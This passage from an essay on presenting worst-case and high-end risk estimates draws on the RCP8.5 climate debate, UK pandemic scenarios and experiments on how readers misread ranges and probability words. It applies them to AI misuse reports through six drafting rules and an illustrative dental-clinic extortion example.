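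The government made a different mistake with its next worst case, in the summer of 2020. With ministers' agreement, that scenario assumed they would take unspecified measures in mid-September to stop infections from rising. The measures they took were too weak, and infections rose until a second national lockdown. The scenario was confidential until it leaked in late October, so the public couldn't see that the "worst case" depended on the government acting effectively. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it published a worst case for misuse that assumed its own safeguards would work.

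### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is one of several scenarios that climate researchers developed for the 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In it, greenhouse gases rise enough to warm the world by about 5°C. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) explains that researchers developed it as a high-emissions scenario, but that scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual".

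"Business as usual" can mean a condition, "if governments adopt no climate policies", or a forecast, "if things go on as they are now". Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* describes RCP8.5 as a glimpse of a world with little or no effort to cut emissions, which is closer to the condition. But according to E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say*, studies often presented it as what would happen if current conditions continued. Even without climate policies, RCP8.5 is only one of many paths emissions could follow.

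In their *Nature* article *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. One of their concerns was that an exaggerated baseline could make the Paris Agreement's goals seem harder to reach than they are.

The baseline also affects estimates of how much a policy would achieve. Suppose climate damage would cost 10% of world income under RCP8.5, 4% under a more likely baseline and 2% with a new policy (these numbers are invented). The policy saves 8% of income against the first baseline but only 2% against the second, so treating RCP8.5 as the forecast makes the policy look four times as valuable.

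Several climate scientists objected to the article. *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020) criticised it on the day it came out and linked it to an earlier piece in which Hausfather had predicted about 3°C of warming under business as usual, rather than the 3°C to 5°C scientists usually cited. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the "business as usual" label, as the last IPCC report had suggested, but didn't think this would change much of substance.

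In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 as "neither problematic nor misleading". They had argued in an earlier paper that it closely tracks the world's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. That is a good reason to use it for the recent past and perhaps the near future, but it is much weaker evidence about 2100, because scenarios that are similar over 15 years can be very different by the end of the century. Critics also found that newer scenarios with lower emissions fitted the near-term totals better than the updated version of RCP8.5.

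Both sides have a point, because they are partly arguing about different uses. An engineer designing a sea wall to last a century has good reason to test it against RCP8.5, while an economist estimating the benefits of a new policy needs a central baseline. The label "business as usual" made it hard for readers to tell whether a study was using RCP8.5 as a stress test or as a baseline. A study using RCP8.5 could have avoided most of the confusion by stating the scenario's assumption about climate policy and showing results for a middle scenario beside the RCP8.5 results. Giving RCP8.5 a probability would have been harder, since future emissions depend partly on how governments respond to the projections.

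## How can a report keep its bounding case from being read as typical?

In 2009, people read 65,000 deaths as a prediction despite Sir Liam Donaldson's caveat. Experiments help explain why, because they show that many readers take the top of a range for the correct figure and others treat every value in it as equally likely. A report can reduce both mistakes by giving the central estimate first, keeping the two figures together and stating the chance that the true value is above the high one. Experiments on weather forecasts, health risks and climate projections support some of this advice, and the rest comes from people with long experience of explaining risks.

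### How people read a range

The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early experiment by Johnson and Slovic in which people read about a chemical in drinking water. The text put the most likely risk of cancer at 1 in 1,000,000 and gave a range from zero to ten times that figure. About half the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one, even though the text gave a most likely figure. The respondents were a convenience sample of Americans, so the share could differ among other readers.

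Readers can also make the opposite mistake and give extremes too little weight. In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, people saw experts' climate projections and then gave their own upper and lower bounds, which were less extreme than the experts' at both ends. When the experts gave ranges and also disagreed with one another, the typical reader's range was about a third narrower than the experts'. A bounding case may therefore alarm some readers while others discount it.

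People also differ in how they imagine the values inside a range. *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of this. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants chose between three descriptions: all values are equally likely, the central values are more likely, or the extremes are more likely. Without further information, similar numbers of people chose "equally likely" and "central values more likely", and a few chose "extremes more likely". When the researchers added a best estimate and a confidence level, fewer people thought that the values were equally likely or that the extremes were more likely.

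The evidence is mixed on whether numeracy helps. The more numerate people in that research tended to expect central values, but *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate participants were more likely to assume a roughly flat distribution, even though their estimates were more accurate overall.

A reader who assumes that every value in an interval is equally likely will make large errors when the distribution is skewed. In the earlier example of extortion attacks on dental clinics, the 90% interval for the extra annual damage runs from about $6,000 to $1.7 million. This reader would expect extra damage of about $870,000, the midpoint, and a 50% chance of exceeding it. In the model, that chance is only about 11%.

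Readers can also interpret a vague range to fit their hopes or fears. Two studies in *Seeing What You Want to See* found that people's motivations and worldviews affected the distribution they saw in an ambiguous range. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

### Charts that look like forecasts

Some readers mistake a picture of uncertainty for a definite quantity. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) calls this the deterministic construal error. Savelli and Joslyn found it in 2013 while testing weather forecasts. They drew a bracket around a forecast temperature to show the range with an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low.

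The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends and a key inside the forecast, but people kept making the mistake at about the same rate. Some made it even when the forecast gave only one temperature with a plus-or-minus sign, even though reaching the wrong answer then required arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the picture with text giving the same information, 94% identified the numbers correctly.

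Weather websites usually show a high and a low, so these readers saw what they expected. NWS Fort Worth, a local office of the US National Weather Service, stopped displaying temperature ranges this way because they confused people. A reader of an AI report could easily mistake the top of an error bar for the damage done by a very skilled attacker, when it describes uncertainty about the average attacker. Experts make similar mistakes. In another study that *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* cites, a third of professional weather forecasters read a deeper colour on a map as more rain, when it meant a higher chance of rain.

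Savelli and Joslyn also found that people who saw only a single forecast temperature expected a wider spread of outcomes than people who saw the interval. If this is also true of AI risks, leaving out the bounding case may lead readers to imagine one higher than the analysts' own. But the finding may not carry over to AI risks, because most people have years of experience with wrong weather forecasts and none with estimates of AI misuse.

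### "Could", "possible" and "low"

Writers often introduce a high figure with "could" or "up to", but these words don't tell readers how likely it is. Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) describes an experiment in which 100 tested batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. When asked how long a battery "can" last, people answered 3.5 hours, even if as few as 5% of the batteries lasted that long. They also chose the top value for "possible". Yet in research cited by *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, when people gave "possible" a numerical probability, their answers clustered near 5% and near 55%. An analyst may therefore describe a 5% outcome as "possible" while some readers take it to be more likely than not.

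The word "low" is no clearer. Teigen describes a proposed scale for medical risks that labels those above 1% "high" and only those below 0.01% "low". Students and doctors understood "low risk" as roughly 5% to 10%, far into the scale's "high" category. Anthropic gives no probabilities for its ratings of "low" and "very low", so readers can't check their interpretation against the intended meaning. Teigen also lists "it cannot be ruled out", which AI developers often use, among expressions too vague to be useful.

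The severity of the outcomes makes this misreading worse. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites evidence that people read a higher probability into a phrase when the outcome is severe, so "unlikely" may sound more probable for a biological attack than for a delayed train.

Official definitions of probability phrases help only partly. *Verbal probabilities* compared people's interpretations with guidelines used in US intelligence. The two matched almost perfectly for "roughly even chance" but less well for "likely" and "unlikely". Printing the number beside the phrase improves interpretation, according to research cited in the greenhouse gas study. Teigen reports a recommendation to put the number first, as in "a 5% chance (very unlikely)", because people tend to keep their own meaning for a word even after reading a numerical explanation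 of it.

Wording can also change what people decide. In an experiment by Teigen and Brun, participants advised a patient on a new migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help. Only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", although people assign both phrases a probability of about 30% to 35%. When participants saw only a number, 58% recommended it. A risk report's wording can therefore push readers in either direction without changing a figure, so it is safer to state both sides, such as a 5% chance that damage is above $1.7 million and a 95% chance that it is not.

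### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The evidence on numerical ranges is fairly reassuring for a company that may worry a wide range will make it look evasive or incompetent. In one experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, participants read that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, others saw a range half or twice as wide, and others read only that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* (University of Cambridge, 2020) summarises the whole series of experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website. It reports that numerical ranges helped people grasp the uncertainty and that people still trusted the data and its sources.

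Readers may be less forgiving of uncertainty in a forecast of AI misuse than in an unemployment figure, which describes the present and which statisticians know how to measure. Their reaction may also depend on who admits the uncertainty and what they think causes it. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which college students who read news articles about cancer research rated scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists pointed out the limits of their own work. However, *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* cites a finding that people often blame uncertain risk estimates on the experts' self-interest or incompetence. This is a particular problem for a developer assessing its own product, which therefore has good reason to explain where the uncertainty comes from.

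Readers may trust a high figure printed alone less than a range. Teigen cites a study of climate predictions in which people trusted worst-case scenarios less than complete ranges.

### Sandman's advice on worst cases

In *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004), Peter Sandman, a consultant who has advised companies and governments on explaining risks, recommends never saying "awful" without "unlikely", or "unlikely" without "awful". He thinks people struggle to keep both in mind because an awful outcome calls for precautions while an unlikely one can be forgotten, so most people concentrate on one and neglect the other.

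Sandman compares an undecided audience to people on a seesaw. When a factory's managers insist that an explosion is very unlikely, the neighbours think about how many people it would kill. When the managers describe the deaths in detail, the neighbours point out how unlikely it is. He advises companies to emphasise whichever side they don't want the audience to dwell on. He accepts that some will find this manipulative, and says the best result is an audience that gives both sides about equal attention. A published risk report should aim for that balance, since it will have both frightened and complacent readers.

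He also recommends describing the most likely case and a couple of intermediate ones, and making clear that the worst case is a possibility, not a prediction. He warns against hiding it in a technical appendix, where a critic will eventually find it and accuse the company of concealment. In CIDRAP's *Talking about a flu pandemic worst case scenario* (2007), he shows that the same estimate of 2 to 7 million deaths sounds serious if a pandemic "could kill as many as" that number and mild if it "probably would kill only" that number.

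Most of this comes from Sandman's work with clients, but he also cites a study by the National Institute for Chemical Studies. It found that people living near chemical plants became calmer when they learned what to do in an emergency and how the plant and rescue services would respond. It also found that discussing the worst case lowered their estimates of how likely it was. The study supports openness but doesn't test his rule about pairing the two words. The neighbours also received instructions they could follow, which few readers of an AI risk report will get.

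He warns that assessments of everyday pollution often err on the side of caution, but assessments of catastrophes tend to leave out ways a disaster could happen that nobody has thought of. This warning applies especially well to AI. An author who writes "unlikely" should add that the probability is itself uncertain.

### Choosing a label

The names for high figures lead readers to different assumptions. The experiments above did not compare these four directly, so the middle column is partly inference:

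| Label | What readers may assume | What they still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Nothing worse can happen, or this is what the experts expect | How likely it is, and that worse outcomes exist |
| Reasonable maximum | Experts have agreed on a sensible ceiling | That some real cases can be above it |
| Upper estimate | This is the top of a range | How likely a higher value is |
| 95th percentile | The figure is precise, or the outcome is 95% likely | Whether it describes attackers, years or the analysts' beliefs |

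"Worst case" is the poorest choice of label. Sandman points out that critics can always imagine something worse, which makes the author appear to have understated the risk. "Reasonable maximum" sounds more careful but also suggests a limit. People take such limits literally. Teigen reports that they judge a forecast correct if the outcome falls inside its range and wrong if it falls just outside, whatever confidence level the forecaster gave.

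"Upper estimate" is less dramatic, and "95th percentile" is best for specialists, but percentages confuse many readers. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* cites a German survey in which most people thought that a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. For a general audience, "high estimate, with a 5% chance that the true figure is higher" is longer but much harder to misread. If the figure is a scenario chosen by judgement, the author should describe the scenario and say that it has no probability. NWS Fort Worth explains high-end forecast amounts as "a reasonable worst case to prepare for", so the public at least knows what the number is for.

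### Six drafting rules

1. Give the central estimate first and say whether it is the median or the mean. Readers who have a best estimate are less likely to treat the whole range as equally probable, and the first number they see may become their anchor.
2. Never print either figure without the other. On its own, the high figure looks like a forecast, as it did during swine flu, and the central one hides how much worse things could be.
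3. Say what the percentile is a percentile of. Otherwise, readers may take a pessimistic estimate of the average attacker for the damage done by the worst ones.
4. State the chance that the true value is above the high figure. This shows that the figure isn't a ceiling and that exceeding it is unlikely.
5. List the inputs set high, along with any cautious assumption behind both figures. EPA requires its assessors to explain how the caution in their assumptions relates to the type of figure they report, because readers can't see it in the result.
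6. Put both figures in the summary and the press release. Most people will read nothing else, and journalists can't restore a central estimate that the author has left out.

Experiments support including a best estimate and adding numbers to probability words. The advice to keep the figures together, list the inputs and repeat both figures in the press release is based mainly on practice. The case for putting the central estimate first is also incomplete. Half of Johnson and Slovic's respondents chose the highest number even though they were given a most likely one, and *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* mentions advice not to emphasise the median on a graph because doing so might distract from the uncertainty.

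*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock index under a best-case or worst-case scenario. Their forecasts changed if they had also seen a scenario with the opposite outlook. A low central estimate could likewise make a bounding case beside it seem more extreme than it would alone.

### A summary sentence, rewritten

The dental clinic model gave a median of $100,000 a year and a 95th percentile of about $1.7 million. A hurried author might summarise this as:

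"The new AI system could cost dental clinics up to $1.7 million a year."

"Up to" turns a figure with a 5% chance of being too low into a ceiling. "Could" gives no probability, and a journalist may shorten it to "will". With no other number in the sentence, readers will probably remember $1.7 million as the expected cost, although it is 17 times the median. This version is better:

"We estimate that the new AI system will add about $100,000 (median) to the cost of extortion attacks on dental clinics in an average year, with a 5% chance that it will add more than $1.7 million."

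The author can then put the mean in a small table for readers who want to compare costs and benefits:

| Estimate | Extra damage in an average year | Chance that the true figure is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Median (central estimate) | $100,000 | 50% |
| Mean | $450,000 | 19% |
| 95th percentile (high estimate) | $1.7 million | 5% |

A note under the table should explain that these chances describe the analyst's uncertainty about an average year, so the damage in one bad year could be greater. The simulation didn't set any input high, but it treated the three inputs as independent. The note should also say that the high estimate would be $5.6 million if each pair had a correlation of 0.5. The rewritten sentence is short enough to use unchanged in a press release. If a headline doesn't have room for both figures, it is better to leave both out.

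None of the experiments described here tested the six rules on readers of AI risk reports. A developer could test them cheaply by showing the two summaries to separate groups before publication. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* recommends starting with an open question, because researchers in many studies give away the answer by telling people they are looking at uncertainty. The developer could ask, "How much damage do the analysts expect?" If many readers of the better version still answer $1.7 million, that version needs another draft.
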